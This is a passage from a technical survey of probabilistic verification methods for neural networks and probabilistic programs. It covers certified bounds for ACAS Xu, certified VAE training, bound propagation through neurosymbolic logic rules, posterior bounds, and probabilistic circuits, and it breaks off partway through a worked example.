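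The limits are valid after every round, so a user can stop at any time and still have a certified bound. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the limits converge on the true value, provided the output has zero probability of landing exactly on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. The inputs can follow any distribution that has a formula for the probability of falling in a given box. Correlated normal variables don't meet this condition directly, but one can write them as a linear function of independent ones and add that function to the network as an extra first layer. This would suit a decoder, whose latent variables usually have a normal prior.

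PV's proof assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, and Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors in the probabilities to future work.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that give collision-avoidance advice to crewless aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Boetius and colleagues used a desktop computer without a graphics processor to bound how often three of the networks break a safety rule when the inputs are uniformly distributed. An older exact tool, ProVe_SLR, supplies the true values. The table gives the gap between PV's lower and upper limits, in percentage points.

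| Network | Exact value | Time for exact value | PV's gap after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 2.75 | 1.65 | 0.63 |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 3.31 | 1.55 | 0.21 |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 3.23 | 1.55 | 0.60 |

After an hour, for example, PV had proved that the first network breaks the rule between 1.12% and 1.75% of the time. Ten thousand random runs would almost immediately estimate its 1.43% rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, but only with 95% confidence. Between ten seconds and one hour, each halving of the proven range's width multiplied PV's running time by roughly 4 for one network and 16 for another. At those rates, narrowing the range to one in a million would be infeasible. A network that never breaks the rule can be much easier to verify, because a few large boxes may be enough for the proof, as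 in the two-neuron program.

Li and colleagues choose their cuts more selectively. They sample points near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and fit a regression tree, which divides a region into boxes, so that small boxes appear only along the boundary. On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the gap between their upper and lower limits was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds on a fast graphics processor. Another tool, ProbStar, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points. Ordinary branch and bound did not finish within two hours, but Li and colleagues ran a version that always cuts the longest side of a box, a rule that Boetius and colleagues had found less efficient than another.

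The rocket-landing controller, with nine inputs and only 100 neurons, was much harder. In four tests, the gap was 8 to 65 percentage points after 13 to 34 seconds. Li and colleagues stopped the search once no undecided box held more than a thousandth of the probability, so longer runs would narrow the gap. Even so, a 65-point range for the probability that a controller is safe is of little use to an engineer.

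Verification time seems to depend more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons. Boetius and colleagues trained networks on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and checked whether the predictions treat men and women similarly. With ten neurons and up to seven inputs, PV finished within half an hour. With eight inputs, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values, it timed out after an hour. With four inputs, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took about as long to verify as small ones. But the large networks predicted no better than the small ones, so they may have learned an equally simple boundary.

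### Splitting neurons when there are many inputs

An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so splitting their ranges one at a time is impractical. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the signs of neurons instead. It computes linear bounds for the whole network, then picks a neuron whose sign is undecided and creates one branch where that neuron's input is negative and one where it isn't. In each branch it computes new linear bounds and uses them to bound the probability that the network's input belongs to the branch and gives an acceptable output. Adding these bounds across the branches bounds the total probability of an acceptable output. In the two-neuron program, the three branches have probabilities of about 0.16, 0.34 and 0.5, and *y* stays at or below 1 in all of them.

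They tested whether an image classifier stays correct with at least 95% probability when a little Gaussian noise is added to the image, with a limit of two minutes per case. On classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method settled every case and PV settled a third. With ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about ten million weights, their method settled 57% and PV 7%. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, were harder because a single layer can have tens of thousands of neurons. On the largest of these, a four-layer network for small colour photographs, their method settled a third of the cases and PV none.

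These verdicts are not quite proofs, because Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probability of each branch by sampling. Each branch is a region with many slanted sides, and computing its exact probability in hundreds of dimensions takes too long. Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. Sampling error affects only the estimate of a region's probability, since the claims about the network's behaviour inside the region come from the linear bounds. The verdicts are stronger evidence than running the network on random inputs, but a safety argument that requires a certified bound would need an alternative to sampling.

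### Certified autoencoders

A variational autoencoder is harder to verify than a classifier because its encoder returns a distribution that depends on the image. If an attacker may change each pixel slightly, the encoder can return infinitely many distributions, and a proof has to cover them all.

Earlier work avoided the problem by restricting the network or the question. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders to have small Lipschitz constants. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The two-neuron program has a constant of 1, since its output never changes faster than *z*. At *z* = −1 the output is 0, so it can't exceed 1.5 unless *z* is more than 1.5 away from −1. This proves only that the probability is at most 0.31, a looser bound than the boxes give, because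 a single number describes the whole network. Barrett and colleagues also had to fix the spread of the encoder's distributions and replace the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) presents ApproxLine, a method that considers every image a decoder generates from the straight line between two latent points. A ReLU network turns this line into a chain of straight pieces. There are soon too many pieces to track, so ApproxLine encloses some of them in boxes. It can then prove, for example, that a classifier gives the same answer for all of these images. However, the guarantee covers only that line, which has probability zero under a prior with two or more latent numbers.

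Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, removed both restrictions with a method called CIVET. They look for a region *S* of the latent space that holds at least a proportion 1 − δ of every distribution the encoder can return, and they call it a support set. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of those distributions, *g* the decoder and *M* the error of a reconstructed image. For a distribution *Z*, let *T*(*Z*) be the smallest error level that the reconstruction stays within with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Their theorem is

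$$\min_{Z \in \mathcal{Z}} P(Z \in S) \geq 1 - \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{Z \in \mathcal{Z}} T(Z) \;\leq\; \max_{z \in S} M(g(z))$$

The theorem holds because every point in *S* has an error no larger than the maximum on the right, and every distribution the encoder can return puts at least 1 − δ of its probability in *S*. So whichever distribution the attacker causes, the error is at most that maximum with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem replaces infinitely many distributions with one region, on which the decoder is an ordinary network that bound propagation can handle.

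Any region that holds enough probability works, and Xu and colleagues use boxes. Suppose the encoder returns a normal distribution for a single latent number, and interval arithmetic proves that its mean is between 0 and 0.5 and its standard deviation is at most 0.5. They extend the range of means by the same amount on both sides to get the box, and prove that it holds the least probability when the distribution is centred at one end of the original range and has the largest spread. For δ = 0.05 the extension is about 0.84, so the box is [−0.84, 1.34]. If the decoder were the two-neuron program, interval arithmetic would bound its output on this box by 2.34, and linear relaxation would bound it by 1.

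With more latent numbers, each side of the box has to hold more probability, because the chances of a number falling outside its side add up. In an autoencoder with 32 latent numbers, each side must hold 99.84% for the whole box to hold 95%. Even when the encoder's output is known exactly, each side must then extend 3.2 standard deviations either way, compared with 2 for a single latent number.

Xu and colleagues also train the autoencoder to have small certified errors. At each training step they compute boxes that hold 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability, use intervals to bound the decoder's error on each box, and adjust the weights of both networks to reduce a weighted sum of the three bounds. They compare this with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructed images. The certified errors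 hold when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.1 of the full brightness range for handwritten digits (MNIST), and by up to 8/255 for small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Training method | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.1426 | 0.0041 | 0.2098 |
| Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0043 | 0.0760 |
| CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0062 | 0.0153 |

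Part of the gain comes from the networks being easier to analyse. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 autoencoder, the stronger of two attacks produced an error of 0.08 and the certified upper bound was 0.21, so the true worst case is somewhere between the two. With CIVET, the figures were 0.012 and 0.015.

Certified training increased the reconstruction error on unaltered images by between 17% and 51% across four settings, and by more when the certificate had to cover larger changes. Xu and colleagues say that certified training of other kinds of network has a similar effect. Certified training also took 296 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 for ordinary training, mostly because each step passes three boxes through the decoder. Using only the 95% box reduced this to 86 minutes, but raised the error on unaltered images to 0.0075 and the certified error to 0.0219.

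CIVET did better than the Lipschitz method in most comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 2/255, its certified error was 0.0055, compared with 0.0105 for the Lipschitz method, and it was also more accurate on unaltered images. The Lipschitz method had a slightly lower certified error for large changes to the digit images.

Xu and colleagues also tested FIRE, an autoencoder that predicts the radio channel from a 5G base station to a phone so that the phone needn't report it. For interference of up to 25% of the signal's average amplitude, the certificate for the ordinary network guaranteed a signal-to-noise ratio of only −2.35 decibels, meaning more noise than signal. Training with CIVET raised the guarantee to 13.88 decibels but lowered the ratio in normal conditions by about 2 decibels.

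These certificates cover the encoder and decoder together. They don't show that the encoder's distribution is close to the true posterior, so they can't correct a poor guide. They hold at δ = 0.05, which leaves one draw in twenty outside the guarantee.

The theorem also applies to a decoder whose latent variables come from the prior, since the set of distributions can contain just one. For twenty standard normal latent variables and δ of one in a million, the box has to extend 5.45 either way on each axis. If bound propagation proves that the decoder's output is acceptable everywhere in that box, the probability of an unacceptable output is at most one in a million. But the corners of the box are 24 units from the centre, while all but a millionth of the prior's probability lies within about 8, so the proof has to cover many latent values that the program will almost never draw. The theorem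 also allows a ball of radius 8.1, which would hold enough probability and avoid the corners, but interval arithmetic works with boxes.

### The size of network that verifiers handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, gives a rough idea of the current scale. Entrants must determine whether a property holds for every input in a region, and tools based on branch and bound, such as α,β-CROWN, have led recent rounds. Wang and Tsiotras took some of the networks in the 2025 benchmarks, ranging from controllers with a handful of inputs to classifiers of small photographs with 3,072 inputs, and posed their 95% question about random noise instead, again allowing two minutes per problem. The table shows the share of problems that PV settled by splitting inputs, and the better result from two versions of their own method, which splits neurons.

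| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | Splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 92% | 100% |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 784–3,072 | 17% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting neurons did better than splitting inputs on every benchmark with thirty or more inputs. With five or fewer inputs, splitting inputs did better on two of three benchmarks. A decoder with twenty latent variables falls between these sizes, and its output layer may have hundreds of pixels, each with its own bound to prove.

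The largest networks in these tests have millions of weights, but each test covers only a small region of inputs. With a little noise around one photograph, the inputs to many neurons stay positive or stay negative, and linear relaxation treats those neurons exactly. Drawing *z* from a prior covers the decoder's whole input range, so a decoder with the same number of weights could be much harder to bound. All of these methods assume fixed weights. If the weights are random too, as in a Bayesian neural network, there are thousands or millions of random quantities instead of a few.

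## Carrying bounds through logic and through conditioning on data

Suppose a verifier has proved that, for one dashcam image, a network puts the probability of a red light between 0.5 and 0.7. An engineer usually cares about the behavior of the whole program, such as how likely the car is to accelerate into the light. Answering that question requires carrying the range through the code around the network. Logical rules can preserve most of the range's precision, but conditioning on data can destroy it, especially when the data are images.

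### How a rule becomes arithmetic

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) developed DeepProbLog by adding neural networks to ProbLog, a language whose programs combine logical rules with facts that each have a probability. In one of their ProbLog examples, a burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake 0.2, and a neighbour, Mary, hears the alarm with probability 0.5. Either event sets off the alarm, and Mary calls if it goes off and she hears it. The facts are independent. The probability that Mary calls is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations of facts in which she does.

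The number of combinations doubles with every fact, so ProbLog avoids listing them:

1. It keeps only the facts and rules that bear on the query. A fact about another neighbour, John, drops out.
2. It writes the query as a logical formula: Mary hears the alarm, and there is an earthquake or a burglary.
3. It rewrites the formula so that alternatives never overlap. "An earthquake or a burglary" becomes "an earthquake, or a burglary without an earthquake".
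4. It replaces "and" with multiplication, "or" with addition and "not" with subtraction from 1.

The result is an arithmetic circuit, which here computes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14. Without the third step, the sum would double-count the cases where both events occur. That step, called knowledge compilation, can take exponential time, but the same circuit then works for any probabilities of the facts.

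In DeepProbLog, a network can supply some of those probabilities. In the standard example, a program adds two handwritten digits. If the network gives the first image probability 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second image 0.2 and 0.6, the probability that the digits add up to 1 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. The rule for addition is exact, and only the digit probabilities come from the network.

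### A rule for braking

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, extend bound propagation to programs of this kind. In their main example, two networks look at the same dashcam image. One gives the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it always does exactly one of the two actions. Compilation turns the rule into a formula for the probability that the car obeys it:

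$$p = \text{brake} + \text{accelerate} \times (1 - \text{red light}) \times (1 - \text{car in front})$$

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, *p* is 0.724. The formula is correct because braking and accelerating are two outcomes of a single choice. Their probabilities come from a softmax layer, which turns a network's outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1. If the program drew the two actions separately, it could draw both or neither, and the probability of obeying the rule would be 0.497.

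Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every permitted change to the image, the probability of a red light lies in [0.5, 0.7], of a car in [0.7, 0.9], of accelerating in [0.2, 0.4] and of braking in [0.6, 0.8]. Interval arithmetic then puts the last two factors, 1 − red and 1 − car, in [0.3, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.3], and *p* in [0.606, 0.860]. But the upper limit combines a braking probability of 0.8 with an accelerating probability of 0.4, and the two must sum to 1. Substituting 1 − brake for accelerate gives the tighter range [0.612, 0.830].

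Intervals give the same tight range if we first rewrite the formula as

$$p = 1 - \text{accelerate} \times \big(1 - (1 - \text{red light})(1 - \text{car in front})\big)$$

Each quantity now appears only once, so interval arithmetic loses no dependence between terms. A compiler could choose the form of the circuit to avoid repeated quantities. Even the tight range may include combinations that no image can produce, because both networks see the same pixels and a change that hides a red light might also affect the choice of action.

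The formula also assumes that the red light, the car in front and the choice of action are independent once the image is given. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of independence in its definition of such systems. This assumption can fail, for instance if glare on the lens makes both detections doubtful at once. Without any assumption about how the events depend on one another, the same four probabilities allow the probability of obeying the rule to be anything from 0.70 to 0.90, instead of exactly 0.724. Bounds on the networks' outputs don't cover this uncertainty, because it comes from the program around the networks.

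For verification, Manginas and colleagues combine both networks and the circuit in one PyTorch module and export it as an ONNX file. The circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so a verifier treats it as a few more layers. Exporting the logic together with the networks removes one of the manual steps that a Pyro program needs.

### Why exact limits are hard to compute

Exact limits were easy to find for the braking rule because a higher probability of a red light always lowers *p*, whatever the other values are. In other rules, the direction can depend on the other inputs. The formula is still linear in each variable when the others stay fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur at corners of the box of ranges, where every variable is at one end of its range. With *n* network outputs, there are $2^n$ corners to check.

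Manginas and colleagues conclude that computing exact bounds is NP-hard for a compiled circuit. They place the problem without compilation in a harder class, NP^#P, where checking one candidate answer requires counting over exponentially many cases. Their argument is only a sketch because it shows that checking every corner is slow but does not rule out a faster method.

For uncompiled formulas, suppose some variables are fixed at a probability of 0.5 and the others can range from 0 to 1. The formula's maximum probability of being true exceeds 0.5 exactly when some true-or-false setting of the free variables makes the formula true for more than half the settings of the fixed ones. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard problem called E-MAJSAT, which is known to be as hard as any in the class.

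Even a single unaltered image can require a lot of computation. Adding two numbers of *N* digits each involves $10^{2N}$ combinations of digits. Valentin and colleagues reduce the work by fixing one digit at a time and using a helper procedure, which they call an oracle, to check whether the answer is already settled. If the last digits are 3 and 4, for example, the sum can't end in 5, so the algorithm skips every combination of the remaining digits. An approximate version stops early with a guaranteed limit on its error. These guarantees cover the calculation for one image and assume that the network's probabilities for it are correct.

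### Tests on digits and on dashcam images

Manginas and colleagues tested two ways of bounding the probability of the correct sum in a digit-addition task with two to six images per sum. Both use interval arithmetic to bound the outputs of the digit classifier, a small convolutional network with 98% accuracy. The first also uses interval arithmetic for the circuit, while the second uses Gurobi, an optimisation solver, to find the exact minimum and maximum of the circuit's formula over the classifier's output ranges. The table shows results when each pixel may change by up to 0.001. The ranges are average certified bounds on the probability of the correct sum, and "robust" means the share of cases in which the method proves that no permitted change alters a correct answer.

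| Digits | Intervals: range | Intervals: robust | Solver: range | Solver: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 90.60% | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 86.11% | 0.815–0.972 | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 81.21% | 0.764–0.962 | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 76.67% | 0.731–0.928 | 78.31% |

Passing the intervals through the circuit loosened them very little. The lower limits fall roughly as 0.93 to the power of the number of digits, as we would expect if the classifier's certified probability for each correct digit were about 0.93. On that trend, the average lower limit would fall to one half at ten digits, even with a perfect method for carrying bounds through the logic. Most of the looseness therefore seems to come from the network.

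The solver needed far more computation than the interval method, which finished every experiment on a single processor thread, while Gurobi could use up to 1,024. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, the solver settled no case of five or six digits within 72 hours, and with changes of up to 0.001 it settled fewer than 5% of the six-digit cases. Marabou, an exact network verifier, couldn't load the combined file because it doesn't support softmax, and it took 314 seconds per image to verify the digit classifier alone.

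The braking rule was the more realistic test. Manginas and colleagues selected 3,143 dashcam video frames in which the car's behaviour fitted the rule. They used 80% of the frames to train a six-layer network for each of the two tasks, and the networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate on the rest. Each image has 230,400 numbers, and each verification took about 0.09 seconds.

| Largest change to each pixel | Frames certified |
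|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values are on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a typical camera records brightness in steps of about 0.004. Even the largest change in the table is a quarter of one step, so none of these certificates covers a change the camera could register. The test shows that the method can process networks and images of a realistic size, but it gives little assurance about a car. The interval bounds are very loose over so many layers, so Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounding methods and certified training. Both seem promising, since certified training let Xu and colleagues' autoencoders tolerate changes of 8/255, or about 0.03, on smaller images.

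The certificates also have a modest meaning. They show that *p* stays above 0.5, so a car that obeyed the rule 60% of the time by its networks' own estimates would pass. (They also take for granted that the output labelled "red light" responds to red lights.)

Rules can involve continuous quantities too. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (De Smet, Marra and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepSeaProbLog, in which a network can set the mean and spread of a normal distribution. One example program calls the weather good if it is humid and below 0 degrees (snow), or dry and above 15. DeepSeaProbLog handles the discrete part exactly but estimates the continuous part from random samples, so its answers aren't certified.

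For a rule this simple, one can bound the answer without sampling. Suppose a verifier proves that the predicted mean temperature lies between 10 and 12 degrees, the spread between 3 and 4, and the probability of humidity between 0.1 and 0.2. The chance that the temperature exceeds 15 degrees is then between 0.048 and 0.227, and the chance of good weather is between 0.038 and 0.205. Rules that compare several continuous variables are harder to bound, because computing the bounds requires the volume of a region in several dimensions.

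### A posterior is a ratio

So far the images have only been inputs to the networks. A program can also condition on something it observes, and its answer is then a posterior probability. Let *B* be the unnormalised mass of the bad event, which is the total weight of all the traces in which it happens, and let *R* be the total weight of all the other traces. Then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{B}{B + R}, \qquad \frac{B_{\min}}{B_{\min} + R_{\max}} \;\leq\; P(\text{bad} \mid \text{data}) \;\leq\; \frac{B_{\max}}{B_{\max} + R_{\min}}$$

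If *B* lies in [0.01, 0.02] and *R* in [0.18, 0.30], the posterior probability lies in [0.032, 0.10]. The upper limit depends on the lower limit for *R*, so proving that the bad event has a small mass isn't enough to prove that its posterior probability is small. If a verifier can prove only that *R* is at least 0, the upper limit is 1, however small *B* is.

A verifier that handles only additions and multiplications can avoid the division in the posterior. The posterior $B/(B+R)$ is at most $u$ exactly when $(1-u)B - uR \leq 0$, and for a logic program the left side of this inequality is another arithmetic circuit. Evidence that has low probability under the program is harder to deal with. *DeepSWIP* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) expresses conditional probabilities in neural logic programs as a ratio of two such circuits, and proves that the sensitivity of these probabilities to an error in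 a network's output can grow in inverse proportion to the probability of the evidence.

A traffic program from that paper illustrates the problem. A network predicts from a camera image whether traffic is queued. Rain has probability 0.2 and roadworks 0.1, and there is congestion if traffic is queued or if rain and roadworks coincide. We want to know the probability of roadworks given a report of congestion. The table shows how this probability changes when the network's output rises by 0.009.

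| Network's probability of a queue | Probability of congestion | Probability of roadworks, given congestion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.706 | 0.108 |
| 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.107 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.957 |
| 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.698 |

The difference hardly matters when the image shows a likely queue, but it moves the answer by 26 percentage points when the image shows a clear road and congestion is unexpected. As Habib and colleagues point out, better training can shrink the network's error but can't remove the small denominator. This complicates safety work, which often has to reason from rare observations such as an alarm.

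### Guaranteed bounds without networks

Researchers have built tools that apply the ratio argument automatically to programs without networks. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) uses a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel as an example. Somebody throws a fair die until it shows 6, and every throw turns out to be even. The probability that there was only one throw is two-thirds, because a long run of throws would probably have included an odd number. Most people treat the die as if it had only the faces 2, 4 and 6, which would make the probability one-third.

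The program's loop has no fixed length, so the tool Diabolo follows it for a limited number of rounds and treats the remaining probability as a single quantity. After two throws, the 6 has appeared on the first with probability 1/6 and on the second with probability 1/18. An odd number has appeared with probability 2/3, and the conditioning excludes those runs. The remaining 1/9 is undecided. For the upper limit, Diabolo's basic method adds all the undecided mass to the numerator and leaves it out of the denominator, and for the lower limit it does the reverse. This gives limits of 1/2 and 5/4 for the probability of a single throw.

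The upper limit is useless at this stage, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The formula with *B* and *R* does better because it doesn't count the same mass in two places. Assigning the undecided mass to single throws gives an upper bound of 5/6, and assigning it to longer runs gives a lower bound of 1/2. Both methods improve quickly with more rounds, since only one run in 59,049 is undecided after ten throws.

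Diabolo's second method finds bounds that shrink geometrically as the number of throws grows, so it can also bound the average number of throws. But neither method accepts continuous distributions, so neither can handle a decoder with normally distributed latent variables.

GuBPI, the tool of Beutner and colleagues, does accept them. It computes lower and upper bounds on the weight of the runs in each box of random draws, multiplies these bounds by the box's probability and adds up the results. The lost pedestrian's step counter showed 1.1 km, with a typical error of 0.1 km. If all the runs in a box have a total distance between 0.9 and 1.0 km, their weights range from 13.5% of the maximum at 0.9 km to 60.7% at 1.0 km. The upper bound on the box's contribution is then 4.5 times the lower bound, and using smaller boxes narrows this gap.

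GuBPI can handle walks of unlimited length because the total distance never decreases. Once the pedestrian has walked 1.5 km, GuBPI doesn't need to follow the rest, because the walk's weight can't be more than about one three-thousandth of the maximum. GuBPI took 26 seconds to bound the posterior of a coin's bias.

(As for Pyro's wrong result on the pedestrian, Zaiser and colleagues report that its algorithm seems to assume, without documenting it, that every run makes the same number of random draws.)

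### Images as evidence

The pedestrian program has one measurement, and an autoencoder conditions on 784 pixels. The weights of the pixels multiply, and so do their uncertainties. The following figures are an illustrative calculation, not a published result. Suppose each pixel is normally distributed around the decoder's output with a standard deviation of 0.1, and bound propagation limits each pixel's squared error to a range of width 0.01. This would be the case if the decoder's output were certain to be within 0.1 of the observed pixel. The log-likelihood contains each squared error divided by twice the variance, so its uncertainty is

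$$\frac{784 \times 0.01}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 392$$

The verifier can therefore bound the likelihood only to within a factor of $e^{392}$, or about $10^{170}$. If the masses of the bad event and its alternative are both this uncertain, the certified range for the posterior probability is practically [0, 1]. The decoder bounds are useless for conditioning, even though they are reasonably tight for each individual pixel.

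Finer splitting reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. To bound the likelihood to within a factor of 2, the verifier would have to limit each squared error to a range of about 0.000018. For a pixel about 0.1 away from its prediction, it would have to bound the decoder's output to within about 0.0001. If the output changes by up to 1 for each unit of a latent variable, the boxes must be about 0.0001 wide. Covering the range from −3 to 3 for just four latent variables would take about $10^{19}$ boxes.

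Most of those boxes are unnecessary, because large exponents can also help the verifier: a latent value that reconstructs the image slightly worse is far less probable. Suppose one small box of latent values has a prior probability of one in a million, and the verifier proves that the total squared error there is at most 8, close to the 7.84 that noise alone would produce on average. Suppose it also proves that every bad latent value has a total squared error of at least 9. The likelihood of any bad value is then at most $e^{-50}$ times the likelihood in the small box. Dividing $e^{-50}$ by the box's prior probability gives an upper limit of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ on the posterior probability of the bad event.

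This argument needs an accurate bound in only one small box, and even an untrusted encoder can suggest where to put it. The second proof is harder because it must cover every bad latent value. Bounds on a decoder are loose over large regions, so this may take a great many boxes. The argument also fails when a bad explanation fits the image nearly as well as a good one, as with a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The verifier then needs precise bounds around both.

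Another remedy is to condition on less data. If the program observes one number computed from the image, such as the thickness of the stroke, with the same noise and uncertainty as before, the factor is only $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. With ten such numbers it is about 148. The result is a posterior given the summary, which may be much less informative than the posterior given the whole image. The programmer also has to specify how the summary varies for a given latent value, and there is generally no formula for this when a network computes the summary from noisy pixels.

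A program can avoid that formula by conditioning on an event, such as a summary falling in a certain range. The posterior is then a ratio of two probabilities that concern only forward runs, and the box-cutting methods can bound both. For example, suppose we learn that the two-neuron program's output *y* is at least 0.5 and want the probability that *z* exceeds 1.

- Every *z* above 1 satisfies the condition, so *B* is exactly 0.159.
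- Every *z* from 0 to 1 satisfies it too, and no *z* below −1 does.
- If the verifier hasn't yet decided the values between −1 and 0, the posterior probability lies between 0.19 and 0.32.
- Cutting that box at −0.5 settles everything, and the answer is 0.23.

With a real decoder, the condition could be that a separate classifier labels the generated image a 7. The verifier would have to bound the decoder and the classifier together, over the whole prior. If the condition were rare, the bounds would have to be tighter, because the undecided boxes must have little probability compared with the condition.

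It is unclear whether anyone has certified a posterior under a trained image decoder. Bayesian neural networks, which have random weights, pose a closely related problem. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) bounds the probability that such a network keeps its answer when its input changes slightly. Its algorithms search for regions of weights that are provably safe, expanding them step by step using the network's gradient. The weights in successive layers multiply one another, so the usual exact methods for networks with fixed weights don't apply directly. On standard image benchmarks, the bounds were up to 40% tighter than the best earlier ones. They are computed for a given distribution of weights, so they can't establish that training found the right posterior.

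## The view that learned models should answer probability queries exactly

Conditioning a program on an image produces a ratio of two sums over all the latent values, and with a neural decoder a verifier can often bound those sums only very loosely. Some researchers prefer to learn models for which a computer can calculate both sums exactly. Probabilistic circuits are the best-developed such models. Nobody can read a circuit with millions of learned weights, so it wouldn't satisfy those who want people to audit the whole world model. But if people accept the circuit as the model, its answers to many probability queries are exact except for rounding.

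### A circuit for two warning lights

A probabilistic circuit is a calculation with three kinds of step. A leaf gives the probability of one variable's value under a simple distribution, such as a Bernoulli or a normal. A product node multiplies its inputs. A sum node takes a weighted average of its inputs, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) presents a circuit as a neural network restricted to these operations.

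Suppose a machine has two warning lights, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with 1 for on and 0 for off. It spends 30% of its time in a mode where the first light is on with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. For the other 70% these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Within each mode the lights are independent. The circuit has four leaves, a product node for each mode and one sum node at the top:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = 0.3\, a_1(x_1)\, a_2(x_2) + 0.7\, b_1(x_1)\, b_2(x_2)$$

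Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the leaves for the first mode, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ those for the second. Three queries show how the calculation works:

- Both lights are on with probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.222. This takes one pass through the circuit.
- To find the probability that the first light is on, whatever the second is doing, set both leaves for the second light to 1, because its probabilities of being on and off add up to 1. One pass gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.
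- The probability that the second light is on, given that the first is, takes both passes: 0.222 / 0.55 = 0.404.

The lights are independent within each mode but dependent overall. The second light is on 48% of the time, so if the lights were independent, both would be on with probability 0.264. A thousand lights would have $2^{1000}$ combinations, but computing a marginal would still take one pass through the circuit, in time proportional to its number of connections.

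Peharz shows that conditioning a circuit gives another circuit with the same graph, and that only the leaves and the sum weights change. In the example, learning that the first light is on changes the weights of the two modes from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.49 and 0.51.

Continuous variables work the same way. Replacing each leaf with the probability of its interval gives, in one pass, the probability that every variable lies in its own interval. Suppose two pumps have temperatures that are independent standard normal variables 99% of the time. In the other 1%, the cooling fails and both means rise to 3. Each pump exceeds 3 with probability 0.0063, and both do with probability 0.0025. Treating the pumps as independent would give 0.00004, about 60 times too low.

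### The conditions that make queries easy

Not every graph of sums and products allows this. Suppose a product node multiplies two leaves for the same light, one giving it a 0.9 probability of being on and the other 0.4. The product is 0.36 for on and 0.06 for off, so its total is 0.42, but setting both leaves to 1 gives 1. *Decomposability* prevents this mismatch by requiring the inputs of a product node to concern different variables. *Smoothness* requires the inputs of a sum node to concern the same variables. *On the Relationship Between Probabilistic Circuits and Determinantal Point Processes* (2020) notes that most queries are computationally hard without such conditions.

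Finding the most likely state takes another condition. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024), a review, explains that smoothness and decomposability are not sufficient for it. With the warning lights, a tempting shortcut is to replace the weighted sum with a maximum:

1. The best state in the first mode is "only the first light on", with 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216.
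2. The best state in the second mode is "only the second light on", with 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252.
3. The shortcut therefore picks "only the second light on".

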